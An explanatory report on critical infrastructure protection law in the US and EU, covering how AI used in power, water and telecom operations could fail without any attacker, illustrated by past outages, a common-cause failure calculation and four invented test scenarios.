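# Critical infrastructure protection law and catastrophic failures of AI and other technology

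## What is critical infrastructure protection law?

Critical infrastructure protection law is the body of statutes, directives, mandatory standards and emergency powers that states use to try to keep power, water, communications and similar services running. Critical infrastructure means, roughly, the systems and assets whose loss would seriously harm security, the economy, or public health or safety, though the exact wording varies by legal system. Most of the binding duties fall on operators, the companies and public bodies that run these services.

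Critical infrastructure protection law has no single code. American law combines a one-sentence definition of critical infrastructure from 2001 with a series of presidential directives, binding rules in some sectors and voluntary cooperation in others. The European Union adopted two general laws in 2022, the CER Directive on resilience against hazards of all kinds and the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity. Britain and Australia each take a different approach.

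Critical infrastructure protection law in the United States developed mostly out of fear of deliberate attack. An AI system that badly misjudges the next day's electricity demand, or puts the wrong dose of a chemical into drinking water, could do comparable harm without any attacker. It is unclear whether rules written with attackers in mind also cover such failures.

### Why these services have a law of their own

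Much of this infrastructure belongs to private companies, which weigh their own losses when they decide how much to spend on safety, but most of the loss from a failure may fall on others. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a background study for the US Congress, gives an example from January 2019. On the coldest day of the year, a fire broke out at a minor gas pumping station in the Michigan countryside and set off an explosion. The governor had to ask residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the whole gas distribution system from collapsing, and carmakers temporarily stopped production. The fire was accidental, and the utility's own investigation found that it had maintained the equipment properly and that high winds had made a routine venting process dangerous.

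Economists call a cost that a business imposes on outsiders an externality. *The Challenge of Protecting Critical Infrastructure*, a 2005 article in Issues in Science and Technology, applies this idea to security. It argues that the same decisions produce both efficiency and vulnerability, but that owners routinely account only for efficiency. A utility that installs one very large transformer instead of several smaller ones saves money every year, while the lack of a spare causes losses only when the transformer fails. The article also describes how the District of Columbia's council banned hazardous cargo without a permit within 2.2 miles of the Capitol, after a train crash in South Carolina released chlorine gas and killed nine people. The railroad CSX objected that detours would add hundreds of miles to its shipments, and in March 2005 the federal Surface Transportation Board sided with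 CSX.

There is a respectable case for letting the owners of infrastructure decide how to protect it. They know their systems better than any government department does, and they lose revenue when service stops. *Critical Foundations* (1997), the report of the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection, took roughly this view. It preferred voluntary partnership to new regulation and set the tone for American policy. The argument is weakest for catastrophic failures, which are almost by definition so rare that nobody has statistics on them. An owner can put a price on a pump failure that happens every few years, but markets seldom reward spending against events that rare, as Issues in Science and Technology pointed out.

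### Control rooms and cascading failure

The services also depend on one another, increasingly through computers. Operational technology, or OT, is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers (the switches that cut off an electrical circuit). Unlike a fault in an office system such as billing, a fault in OT can have a direct physical effect, such as opening a valve. In a typical utility, a few people in a control room watch readings from sensors spread over a wide area and send commands back over communication lines. In 1997 the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection was already worried about the spread of such remote control in energy and in water supply, where it controls flow and pressure.

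In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a fault at a substation cuts the power to a town. The electric pumps at the waterworks stop, and water pressure begins to fall. The telephone exchange switches to batteries, which run out some hours later. By then the waterworks may have started a diesel generator, but its control room relied on telephone lines to monitor and control the district's pumping stations. Someone now has to drive to each station, which prolongs the water outage.

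Engineers call this a cascading failure, in which the breakdown of one system causes the next to break down. The 1997 commissioners thought that growing complexity made it more likely that a "rather minor and routine disturbance" would turn into a regional outage. They added that dependencies might go unrecognized until a major failure exposed them. Operators may therefore miss these dependencies when a law requires them to assess their risks in advance.

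### From bombing targets to all hazards

The idea that a country has a few vital points whose loss could cripple it began as a military one. According to the Congressional Research Service, American and British theorists between the world wars speculated that long-range bombing of industry might win a war with relatively few resources. During the Second World War, Allied planners searched the Axis economies for these vital points but had persistent trouble finding them, and those economies often absorbed raids that hit their targets.

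Collier and Lakoff's *System Vulnerability and the Problem of National Survival* describes how American officials preparing for nuclear war in the 1950s came to study the links between facilities in their own country as well as the facilities themselves. One expert told a House committee about a hypothetical dry dock that could withstand a blast of fifty pounds per square inch but drew its electricity from a power plant that could withstand only five, which made the dock's extra strength useless. The head of the Office of Defense Mobilization admitted that the agency could estimate damage to factories but not the effect on production, because it did not know enough about the chains of suppliers behind each product. Elsewhere Collier and Lakoff treat critical infrastructure protection as only one of the responses that grew out of this way of thinking.

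The modern policy dates from July 1996, when President Clinton signed Executive Order 13010. As the Federalist Society's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* recounts, the order listed eight kinds of infrastructure, including telecommunications, electrical power, water supply and emergency services, and created a commission, which reported the following year. The commissioners found no evidence of an impending, crippling cyber attack, but found that the means to carry one out were cheap and spreading. They acknowledged that poor design, accidents and natural disasters could also threaten infrastructure, but said they had concentrated on hostile acts.

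Presidential Decision Directive 63, the White House's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (1998), lists equipment failure and human error among the new vulnerabilities, but its national goal, which had a five-year deadline, covers only protection from intentional acts. The directive also made market incentives the first choice and reserved regulation for cases where the market had materially failed.

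The attacks of September 11, 2001 pushed policy further toward counterterrorism. Earlier that year, the government's budget office had described infrastructure protection and counterterrorism as separate but related missions. Less than half a percent of the $2.6 billion that the administration requested for infrastructure protection in fiscal 2002 overlapped with counterterrorism. For fiscal 2004 the request was $12.2 billion, and the Congressional Research Service judged that infrastructure protection had by then largely become a counterterrorism mission. Congress put the statutory definition of critical infrastructure, which is still in use, in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The White House's 2003 directive, *Critical Infrastructure Identification, Prioritization, and Protection*, defined "protect" as reducing vulnerability to terrorist attacks. It covered other failures in one line at the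 end of a list of miscellaneous agency duties, which directed departments to help reduce the consequences of "catastrophic failures not caused by terrorism."

Then, in August 2005, New Orleans's levees failed during Hurricane Katrina. The following year a federal advisory task force called the existing posture "brittle," arguing that nobody could defend every target and that attackers would find ways around the defenses. The shift reached presidential policy in 2013 with Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21), *Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. It revoked the 2003 directive and directed agencies to consider all hazards, which it defined to include industrial accidents and pandemics as well as cyber incidents and terrorism. An AI malfunction that blacked out a city would fit that definition. But a presidential directive gives orders to federal agencies, not to companies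 such as water utilities, and PPD-21's breadth did not by itself widen any statute or standard that binds those companies.

### Assets and functions

There is a long-standing disagreement about what to protect. One approach is to list the assets whose loss would do the most harm, such as dams, substations and exchanges, and harden them. The other is to start with a function, such as supplying a city with drinking water, and look for ways to keep it going when some of the equipment breaks, including spare capacity, alternative routes and contingency plans that people have practiced. This ability to keep working is usually called resilience.

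Under the asset approach, the US government has struggled to keep useful lists. The Department of Homeland Security's national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. Assets were also counted inconsistently, with San Francisco entering its entire light rail system as one asset while New York entered subway stations individually. A later, stricter priority list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, but officials and others who worked with it told Congress's auditors that the results were of little use. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018 to coordinate protection across sectors, took a different approach by drawing up a set of 55 "national critical functions".

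American policy has never fully chosen between the two. PPD-21 was a less complete break than the Congressional Research Service suggests when it describes the directive as having no specific requirement to identify assets. The first additional duty it gave the Secretary of Homeland Security was to "identify and prioritize critical infrastructure." The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, which replaced PPD-21, moved partly back toward lists.

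The choice matters for AI. Suppose several utilities buy demand forecasts produced by the same AI model. The statutory definition covers virtual systems as well as physical ones, so it doesn't prevent an official from listing the model. But people who compile lists of facilities are unlikely to think of it, while people who ask what the electricity supply depends on should eventually find it.

### Four layers of law

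Most of the rules belong to one of four layers, and a failure that one layer covers can slip past another.

Designation determines which sectors, companies or facilities count as critical. American policy names 16 sectors, each with at least one sector risk management agency, the federal body responsible for working with it. The Environmental Protection Agency fills this role for water. The government mostly invites organizations in these sectors to cooperate, and being in a sector does not in itself subject them to binding rules.

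Operator duties are requirements to assess risks, secure equipment and prepare for trouble. The NERC CIP standards set mandatory cyber and physical security requirements for the high-voltage grid. High-risk chemical plants had their own federal security rules until the program lapsed in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the bill stalled in the Senate.

Incident reporting laws require operators to tell the government when something has gone wrong. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which covers cyber incidents across all sectors and leaves the details to CISA. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, and in February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security was still announcing town hall meetings to hear objections to it.

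Emergency powers let a government give orders during a crisis. The US Secretary of Energy, for instance, can direct grid operators to take particular measures during a declared grid security emergency. The Congressional Research Service lists four qualifying causes: cyber intrusions, electromagnetic pulse attacks, geomagnetic disturbances (the effect of solar storms) and physical attacks. An unintentional software fault is not on that list, so an order responding to one would need some other legal basis.

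### Three roles of AI

AI can be a component of infrastructure, a tool for people who attack infrastructure, or a service that infrastructure and much else depend on. Each role raises different legal questions.

When AI is a component of an operator's own systems, it can fail like any other part. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky write in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid and protecting communications networks. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on a cybersecurity problem they still struggle with. They note that a model that fails at a bank may send someone a needless fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility can leave people without power or water. They also expect AI to displace staff gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it goes wrong.

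Attackers can use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in control systems. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, observes that AI also helps operators better detect and respond to such threats. Of AI's roles, its use by attackers is the one to which existing law is easiest to apply, because rules about cyber attacks generally apply whatever software the attacker used.

The service role is the newest. A utility that uses a model in a distant data center can lose that help when the data center goes down, even if all of the utility's own equipment is working. Data centers in turn depend on power, water and telecommunications. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that disruptions at data centers could set off cascading failures in other critical systems. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the US government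 designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). The group bases its case largely on the threat of attack, but a designation could matter just as much after an ordinary outage.

The component and the service are the main concern here because both can fail without an attacker. They are also easy to neglect. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* argues that governments and companies should treat the infrastructure underneath AI with the same urgency they already bring to defending against AI. It also argues that recent technology outages have shown how little anyone understands about how far such a failure could spread.

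## How could AI cause a catastrophic failure in power, water or communications?

Most AI in power, water and communications networks advises people, but some controls equipment directly, for instance by setting the dose of a chemical. A person may notice bad advice before acting on it, whereas a bad command to a valve takes effect at once. AI did not cause any of the large outages that people usually cite as warnings, so the case for concern rests on how other automated systems have failed and whether AI could fail in the same ways.

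### Where operators use AI now

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from six allied countries, sorts AI by how close it is to the machinery. Some controllers run small, pre-trained models that balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. In control rooms, predictive models flag early signs of equipment trouble and recommend actions to staff. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are mostly used in business offices, where they may work on data exported from the control network.

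Grid operators must schedule power plants before they know how much electricity people will want, so forecasting is a natural use of AI. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90 percent of the state's electric load, describes two of its forecasting tools in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much charge will be left in the grid's batteries, and the other predicts how much power large, flexible customers will draw. Both forecast from two hours to a week ahead, update every hour and average the results of seven models. A separate deep-learning model covers some kinds of extreme weather. ERCOT is also building a tool to detect errors in market prices. Under the existing method, some of these errors could go unnoticed for more than six months.

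AI support for the people who dispatch power plants is at an earlier stage. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department is funding AI tools to assist grid operators in real time. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, sees uses for AI in planning outages, checking whether generators follow instructions and judging the health of transformers. But in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, rules out "autonomous operation of the grid" and says the operator's discretion is more important than ever.

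Regulators don't have a full picture of how individual utilities use AI. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who believes that most utilities would be unable to retrace which information an AI system had used, what it had done and its reasons.

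Some water utilities have gone further toward direct control. At the Hwaseong treatment plant in South Korea, AI calculates how much of each chemical to inject, and a conference summary from the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in setting the doses as minimal. The plant can treat 260,000 cubic meters of water a day and has 25 employees. K-water, the state company that runs it, announced in *AI Water Treatment Plant* that it planned to extend the system to 43 plants by the end of 2024. The city of Daejeon has put a similar system into full operation for coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together and settle out. The city expects to use about 5 percent less coagulant as a result, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*.

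American examples tend to be advisory. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* describes a wastewater plant in Wilmington, Delaware, that receives eight messages a day recommending a disinfectant dose and expects to save about $250,000 a year. Controlling chlorine throughout a city's pipes is still a research problem. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) describes a 2025 competition on the task whose successful entries ranged from fixed rules to deep reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error.

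Telephone and internet companies use machine learning to predict traffic, detect faults and tune radio equipment, and some are starting to let software change network settings. The industry association TM Forum grades network automation from level 0 (fully manual) to level 5 (fully autonomous). Deutsche Telekom announced in 2025 that it was working with Google Cloud on an AI agent to find and correct faults in its mobile network. An agent is software that carries out a series of actions toward a goal with little supervision.

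Agents have reached the power sector too. Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), an essay by the head of a company that sells security for control systems, reports early deployments and serious discussions of agents that would make decisions at battery, solar and wind farms. Staff can also hand control to an AI tool without meaning to. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, a commentary by the security analyst Anna Corsaro, argues that a tool that begins by making recommendations can become the real decision-maker as staff get used to accepting them.

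### Conditions outside the training data

A forecasting model learns from past days how electricity demand varies with temperature, hour and season. Its errors are usually small on similar days, but in a cold spell worse than any in its records, it has to extrapolate. If electric heaters run much harder than past data would suggest, the forecast for the evening could be several thousand megawatts too low. The grid operator would then schedule too few power plants, and a large plant that is cold may need many hours to start. Once the error becomes obvious, the operator can use the spare generation it keeps in reserve and buy whatever power its neighbors can sell. If those run out, it has to disconnect customers to save the rest of the grid.

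People make the same kind of mistake without AI. In its extreme planning case for the winter of 2020–21, the Texas grid operator assumed peak demand of about 67,000 megawatts. It later estimated that demand during the February 2021 storm would have reached nearly 77,000 megawatts if it had not cut customers off.

Conditions can also gradually move away from those in the training data. CISA and its partners call this model drift, and warn that a change in a plant's own processes can make a model less accurate. A water utility might start drawing from a different river, or a cluster of data centers might open in a region whose past records include nothing like them. Drift is hard to notice because, as HSToday points out, a model can keep producing plausible outputs well outside its reliable range without setting off any of the usual alarms.

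Controllers that learn from historical records share this weakness. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a product that starts with a plant's historical data, so it learns indirectly from operators' past decisions. Those records cover thousands of ordinary days and, at a well-run plant, very few emergencies. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) expect that an AI system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically when conditions are truly new.

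### Automated systems that react to one another

If thousands of batteries ran similar AI software that buys electricity when the price drops, a low price would set them all charging at once. The extra demand would push the price up, so they would all stop, and the price would fall again. Each battery would be following a sensible rule, but together they could swing demand up and down faster than power plants can adjust.

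The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 involved a feedback loop among conventional equipment. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high and power plants disconnected to protect their equipment. Some of these plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing them pushed it higher and caused more plants to disconnect. Over 2,000 megawatts of generation disconnected within about 20 seconds, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power moments later. Spain's high-voltage grid was not fully restored until about four the next morning. The Spanish government's inquiry blamed a shortage of voltage control, including plants that had not controlled voltage as required, and found no sign of a cyber attack. Neither investigation named AI as a cause.

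In a smaller incident on July 10, 2024, the grid in northern Virginia lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand when many data centers switched to backup power. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, found that a failed surge arrester on a high-voltage line had led to six brief faults in 82 seconds. The data centers' power supplies counted the resulting voltage dips, switched to backup after three within a minute, and stayed there until staff reconnected them by hand. Grid voltage rose and operators had to lower it, but no wider blackout followed.

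Simple protection settings disconnected those data centers. AI played no part in the decision, though some of the centers may well have been running AI models. Each center was protecting its own computers, but because many had similar settings, the grid in effect lost one very large customer.

### A wrong action at machine speed

Engineers at a telephone company normally try a new configuration on a few routers, the devices that direct traffic, and check the results before extending it to the rest of the network. An AI agent with the right passwords could go through the same stages in minutes. If it has misread a traffic pattern, the change may reach the whole network before anyone has looked at the first results. If the change also cuts off the engineers' access, they can't easily reverse it.

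On July 8, 2022, Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecom companies, had a network failure that did not involve AI. According to the consultants who investigated it for Canada's telecom regulator, staff removed a filter from some routers during the sixth phase of a seven-phase network upgrade. Routing information then flooded the core of the network, which had no overload protection, and crashed it within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service for about 26 hours. Many could not reach emergency services because their phones stayed connected to Rogers' radio masts, which were still transmitting, instead of switching to another company's network.

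The network that engineers used to manage the equipment depended on the same core, so they lost access and took about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers had initially rated the upgrade as high risk, but after the earlier phases went well, a risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating of the sixth phase to low. The investigators did not describe the algorithm as AI, but an AI system that learned from a run of successful changes could easily make the same mistake.

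How much this matters depends on how much control a person has over the automated system. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish between a supervisor who can interrupt the system and a gatekeeper who must approve its actions before it can proceed. They would accept full automation for tasks such as balancing loads within milliseconds, where people are too slow to help, but would require approval before a system reconfigures a network or restores service. Some proposals give the person less control than either role. A guest column in Water Online (2026) describes an agent that changes a treatment plant's settings directly and logs its reasons for a manager to read later. The column says the agent would work within preset safety limits, which would then have to provide most of the protection.

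### Staff who cannot take over

Automation can also make staff less able to step in when it fails. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need during an outage, and may miss safety information that the AI misses. Wastewater Digest reports that operators at one American wastewater plant follow the software's recommendations nearly 100 percent of the time, and presents this as a sign of trust. The trust may be deserved, since the plant has met all its permit limits, but operators who almost never disagree with the software provide little independent check on it. In Wilmington, laboratory results for bacteria take one to three days, so a recommendation that was too low might go undetected for that long.

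The blackout of August 14, 2003 began with a software failure that operators did not notice. A joint US-Canadian task force found that the alarm system at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. Without alarms, conditions looked normal, and the operators did not realize for more than an hour that the system had failed. Three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut off between 3:05 and 3:41. Colleagues elsewhere phoned about signs of trouble, but the operators gave the calls too little weight. A regional coordinator's separate analysis program was also down for part of the afternoon, at one point because someone had forgotten to turn its automatic runs back on. Shortly after 4:00, the failures cascaded across eight US states and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power.

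The alarm system contained an ordinary programming error that nobody had found, and AI was not involved. A modern system that uses AI to prioritize alarms could leave operators equally unaware, and they might find it harder to doubt because it would still show them some alarms.

### One fault in many places

A backup helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the system it backs up. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because they share a component, a model, data or a supplier.

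On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. The update required 21 pieces of input, but the program on each machine supplied only 20, so the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then, including computers at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centers. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's product includes machine-learning models, but AI did not cause the crash. The company's review attributed it to the mismatched inputs and to gaps in testing.

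AI forecasts could also fail at several utilities at once. Utilities are starting to buy AI forecasting from outside companies. Utility Dive reports, for example, that the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper has partnered with Google. If neighboring grids come to rely on one model, its mistakes will tend to affect them on the same day.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. Nuclear safety engineers developed the beta-factor model in the 1970s to estimate how often redundant equipment fails together. Let Q be the chance that one system fails on a given day, from any cause. Beta (β) is the fraction of those failures that come from a cause it shares with the other systems. The shared cause strikes with probability βQ and disables all of them at once. Each system also fails for reasons of its own, with probability (1 − β)Q. For three systems, the chance that all fail on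 the same day is approximately:

P = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]³

Three grid operators might each have a 1 percent chance on any day that the forecast error will exceed their reserves. If their errors are fully independent, β is zero and P, the chance that all three fall short on the same day, is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. That is about once every 2,700 years. If 10 percent of each operator's failures come from a shared model, the first term becomes 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand, and the second is too small to matter. All three then fall short together about once every 2.7 years.

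| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | All three operators fall short on the same day |
|---|---|
| 0 | about once in 2,700 years |
| 0.1% | about once in 250 years |
| 1% | about once in 27 years |
| 10% | about once in 2.7 years |

Each operator would have a bad day about once in a hundred, as before, and none could tell from its own records that its failures had begun to coincide with its neighbors'. Greater accuracy would not easily make up for this. If the shared model halved every operator's failures and β stayed at 10 percent, all three would still fall short together about once every five and a half years. To return to one joint failure every 2,700 years, the model would have to make each operator's failures a thousand times rarer.

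The 1 percent and 10 percent figures are illustrative, and there is no established value of β for shared forecasting models. The calculation assumes that sharing a model leaves each operator's own failure rate unchanged, that a shared fault always hits all three operators, and that one day's errors do not affect the next. It leaves out cases where only two operators fall short, the size of the shortage, possible help from a more distant grid, and the chance that an experienced forecaster overrules the model.

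The calculation's most important omission is probably the weather. A cold front crosses all three territories even if their forecasts come from different models, and those models may use the same public weather data, so real errors are never fully independent. The figure of 2,700 years is therefore too optimistic, and the calculation overstates how much of the danger comes from sharing a model.

### When a hosted model goes away

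An operator can lose the use of a hosted model, which runs in someone else's data center, even if the data center is working. The connection may fail, or the supplier may push out a bad update or go out of business. The operator then returns to older methods, if it still has the software and the people for them. If many operators rent the same model, they all have to do this at the same time.

Dragos advises companies to ask what would happen if an AI application and its data disappeared overnight, and expects a market shake-out to make this more likely. Dragos sells a related product, but the question is fair. Pendleton and colleagues warned in January 2024 that many essential systems depended on a handful of cloud companies, and they see several large cloud outages as evidence for this concern. A long blackout might also shut down the data center running the AI model that the grid operator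 wanted to use to restore power.

Ordinary precautions would help a good deal. CISA and its partners recommend that every AI-enabled process be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and that operators ask suppliers whether a product can run on site. Kolasky also proposes stress-testing the infrastructure behind AI to check that one component's failure does not spread. But manual control requires people who have practiced it, and an operator that adopted AI to cut staffing costs may not have enough of them.

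### What a long outage can do

The Texas blackout of February 2021 shows how deadly a large power failure can be. A severe winter storm froze generating equipment and disrupted the supply of natural gas, while demand for heating soared. At the worst point, the grid operator ordered utilities to cut 20,000 megawatts of demand. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Most died of hypothermia, and others died of carbon monoxide poisoning or when medical equipment stopped working. BuzzFeed News analyzed excess deaths and estimated the toll at about 700.

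Some of these people would have died even if the power had stayed on, and AI did not cause the blackout. A forecasting error alone would probably do less harm than the storm did, because the power plants would still work and the operator could start more of them within hours or a day. The danger would be greatest if the error came during similar weather and left several neighboring regions short of power at the same time, so that none could help the others.

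### Is any of this new?

A skeptic could fairly object that these are familiar risks of software and weather. Freezing temperatures caused most of the damage in Texas, and ordinary code and configuration errors took down Rogers' network and the computers running CrowdStrike's software. Infrastructure operators have also used AI for prediction and anomaly detection for many years, according to CSET's report on a 2024 workshop.

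Older safeguards also work whether or not AI is involved. Protective relays disconnect overloaded equipment regardless of the forecast, and a utility can install a chemical pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose. AI may make blackouts rarer, since ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, finds that traditional forecasting is often inadequate as wind and solar power spread.

AI could make these failures harder to notice and explain, although the skeptic is right about the mechanisms. Engineers can usually trace the behavior of conventional control software to a rule or a threshold, but even the people who built an AI model may not know why it produced a given output. Rogers needed 14 hours to find a fault in a configuration that its own staff had written. If nobody can reconstruct what an AI system did, the search could take longer, and operators might restart the system with the fault still in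 place. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they monitor the systems it affects. Shared models add to the problem because many utilities that once made different small mistakes might now make the same one.

No one has a good estimate of how often these failures will happen. The operators of the largest grids are keeping people in charge for now, which should make the worst cases less likely. Rules written for attackers may miss ordinary software failures, so the law may have a gap even if skeptics are right that an AI failure is just another software failure.

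### Four test cases

Four invented failures can serve as tests of the law. None of them involves an attacker.

In the shared grid forecast scenario, three neighboring grid operators buy their next-day demand forecasts from the same supplier. During a record cold spell, the supplier's AI model forecasts far too little demand for all three. Each operator schedules too few power plants and counts on buying electricity from the others if it runs short. By evening none has any to sell, and all three cut off customers in rotation through the night. The model has run as designed, and no equipment has broken.

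In the water dosing case, a utility that serves about 4,000 people has nobody on site at night. An AI controller from an outside vendor sets the dose of sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that utilities add in small amounts to make water less acidic. After a storm changes the river water, a dirty sensor gives false readings. The controller repeatedly raises the dose, and no separate limit stops it. Several residents suffer burns before the utility shuts off the supply in the morning.

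In the telecom agent case, a national telephone and internet company has authorized an AI agent to reconfigure its routers. The agent mistakes a harmless surge in traffic for a fault and sends a bad configuration to the entire core network within four minutes. Mobile service, internet access and emergency calls fail across the country. Engineers normally reach the routers over the same network, so they have to travel to the equipment, and service does not return for a day.

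In the hosted model outage scenario, dozens of power, water and telecom operators use one company's large AI model to sort alarms, forecast demand and plan repairs. A faulty software update takes the model offline for two days while a storm is damaging power lines. The operators' own equipment still responds to commands, but many operators have cut the staff who used to do the model's tasks. They fall behind on repairs, and outages that should have lasted hours last days.

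## What does the law count as critical infrastructure?

A duty or emergency power can apply to one of the four test cases only if the law covers the grid, waterworks, telephone network or AI model involved. American law defines critical infrastructure by how much harm its loss would cause and leaves officials to decide what qualifies. EU law starts with services that people depend on and mostly regulates the companies that provide them. Australian law lists types of asset in a statute, some with a minimum size.

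### The American definition

The 2001 American definition, in the U.S. Code section titled *Critical infrastructures protection*, covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual," that are vital to the United States. A system or asset is vital if its "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on the country's security, its economy, or public health or safety at the national level. Under this definition, a system or asset's importance depends on the damage its loss would do. President Clinton's 1998 directive instead covered systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government."

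The phrase "systems and assets" can cover a single transformer or a whole regional grid. It does not include companies, so strictly speaking a utility is not critical infrastructure, though much of what it owns may be. The statute gives no rule for where one system ends and another begins. An AI forecast could count as its own system or as a small part of the system that a grid operator uses to schedule power plants. An official who sees it as part of the larger system will find it much easier to treat the forecast as critical infrastructure.

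The phrase "physical or virtual" extends the legal definition to software. An AI model can qualify as critical infrastructure under the same test as a dam, even if a supplier owns the model and a utility only rents it.

The statute sets no minimum number of deaths, affected customers or hours of disruption for a "debilitating impact." But the harm has to be national in scale, because the asset must be vital to the United States and the statute refers to *national* public health. A chemical accident that injures people in one small town would be hard to fit within that definition.

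The definition applies whatever the cause of the loss, so a software fault counts as much as a bomb, and an AI accident is covered if its effects are severe enough. Other parts of the same section support this reading. They state a policy that disruptions should be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable," and they set up a simulation center whose work included teaching policymakers about "unintended or unintentional disturbances."

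The definition has legal effect only through other laws that use it, and some of those laws change it. The Congressional Research Service quotes the version in the law on grid emergencies, which applies to the bulk-power system (the generators and high-voltage network that make up the interconnected grid). Under that version, losing part of the system need only "negatively affect" security or public health, a much weaker test than a debilitating impact. Federal sentencing guidelines for computer crime have no loss test and cover whatever is "vital" to national defense, the economy or public health. The same substation could count as critical under one of these definitions and not under another.

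Advisory wording can gain legal force. In March 2020 CISA issued guidelines on critical infrastructure workers to help states decide who could keep going to work during the pandemic. Some states made the guidelines binding by writing them into their own rules.

### Systems that run but give wrong answers

The phrase "incapacity or destruction" is the hardest to apply to AI. A model that greatly underestimates electricity demand still delivers its forecast on time and in the usual format, and in everyday speech nobody would call it incapacitated.

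The text is unclear on whether "incapacity" covers a waterworks that keeps running but sends out caustic water. One can reasonably argue that it does, because incapacity means being unable to do a job, and the job of a waterworks is to supply water that people can drink. But Congress paired the word with "destruction," which suggests a system that has stopped. Congress also used the broader phrase "disruption of the operation" elsewhere in the same section, so it had wider language available.

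CISA lists 55 national critical functions, such as supplying water and transmitting electricity, under the headings connect, distribute, manage and supply. Its definition of these functions closely follows the statute but replaces "incapacity or destruction" with the clearer "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction," which plainly covers a water supply containing a dangerous dose of sodium hydroxide. But CISA uses the functions for its own risk analysis, and they impose no duties on operators.

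The difference in wording hardly matters for a grid or a large waterworks. The 2001 definition depends on how important an asset is, whatever accident eventually happens. If losing a city's waterworks would be debilitating, the waterworks is critical infrastructure even if the accident is that it delivers bad water.

The difference matters for an AI system considered on its own. Suppose the model in the shared grid forecast case had gone offline a week before the cold spell. The three operators would have noticed immediately and gone back to older methods, perhaps with little harm. Judged by the effects of its incapacity, the model looks unimportant, but it is dangerous when it stays online and gives wrong forecasts. A definition based on loss therefore underrates any system that does more harm by being wrong than by being absent, which includes much of the AI that advises control rooms.

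### The 16 sectors

Presidential directives sort American infrastructure into 16 sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defense industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government facilities, health care, information technology, nuclear power, transportation, and water. The commercial facilities sector includes shops and hotels, and the government facilities sector contains nearly 900,000 structures. A company can belong to a sector without owning anything whose loss would be debilitating.

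The information technology sector includes software developers and service providers, so it already covers companies that host AI models. Some advocates want AI to have its own sector, but the government has been cautious about adding sectors. In a 2021 review, the Department of Homeland Security considered adding space and the bioeconomy but did not formally recommend either.

An issue brief from Auburn University (2025) argues that the United States has stretched the term "critical infrastructure" so far over thirty years that it no longer helps anyone set priorities. Cramer (2024), in *Critical Shrinking*, calls the American definitions "indistinct and tautological" and suggests that some industries may claim to be critical to attract government money or attention. The charge of circularity is fair, because something is critical if it is vital, and vital if losing it would be debilitating.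 But the vagueness is useful, because a precise list drawn up in 2001 would almost certainly have left out AI models.

### Attempts to make a list

The national asset database, which included petting zoos, was an early attempt to apply the definition. Starting in 2004, the Department of Homeland Security asked states and territories to nominate assets. In 2006 the department's inspector general found many entries "whose criticality is not readily apparent" and no assurance that the database included the assets that were critical. The department described the database as comprehensive in its national plan that year.

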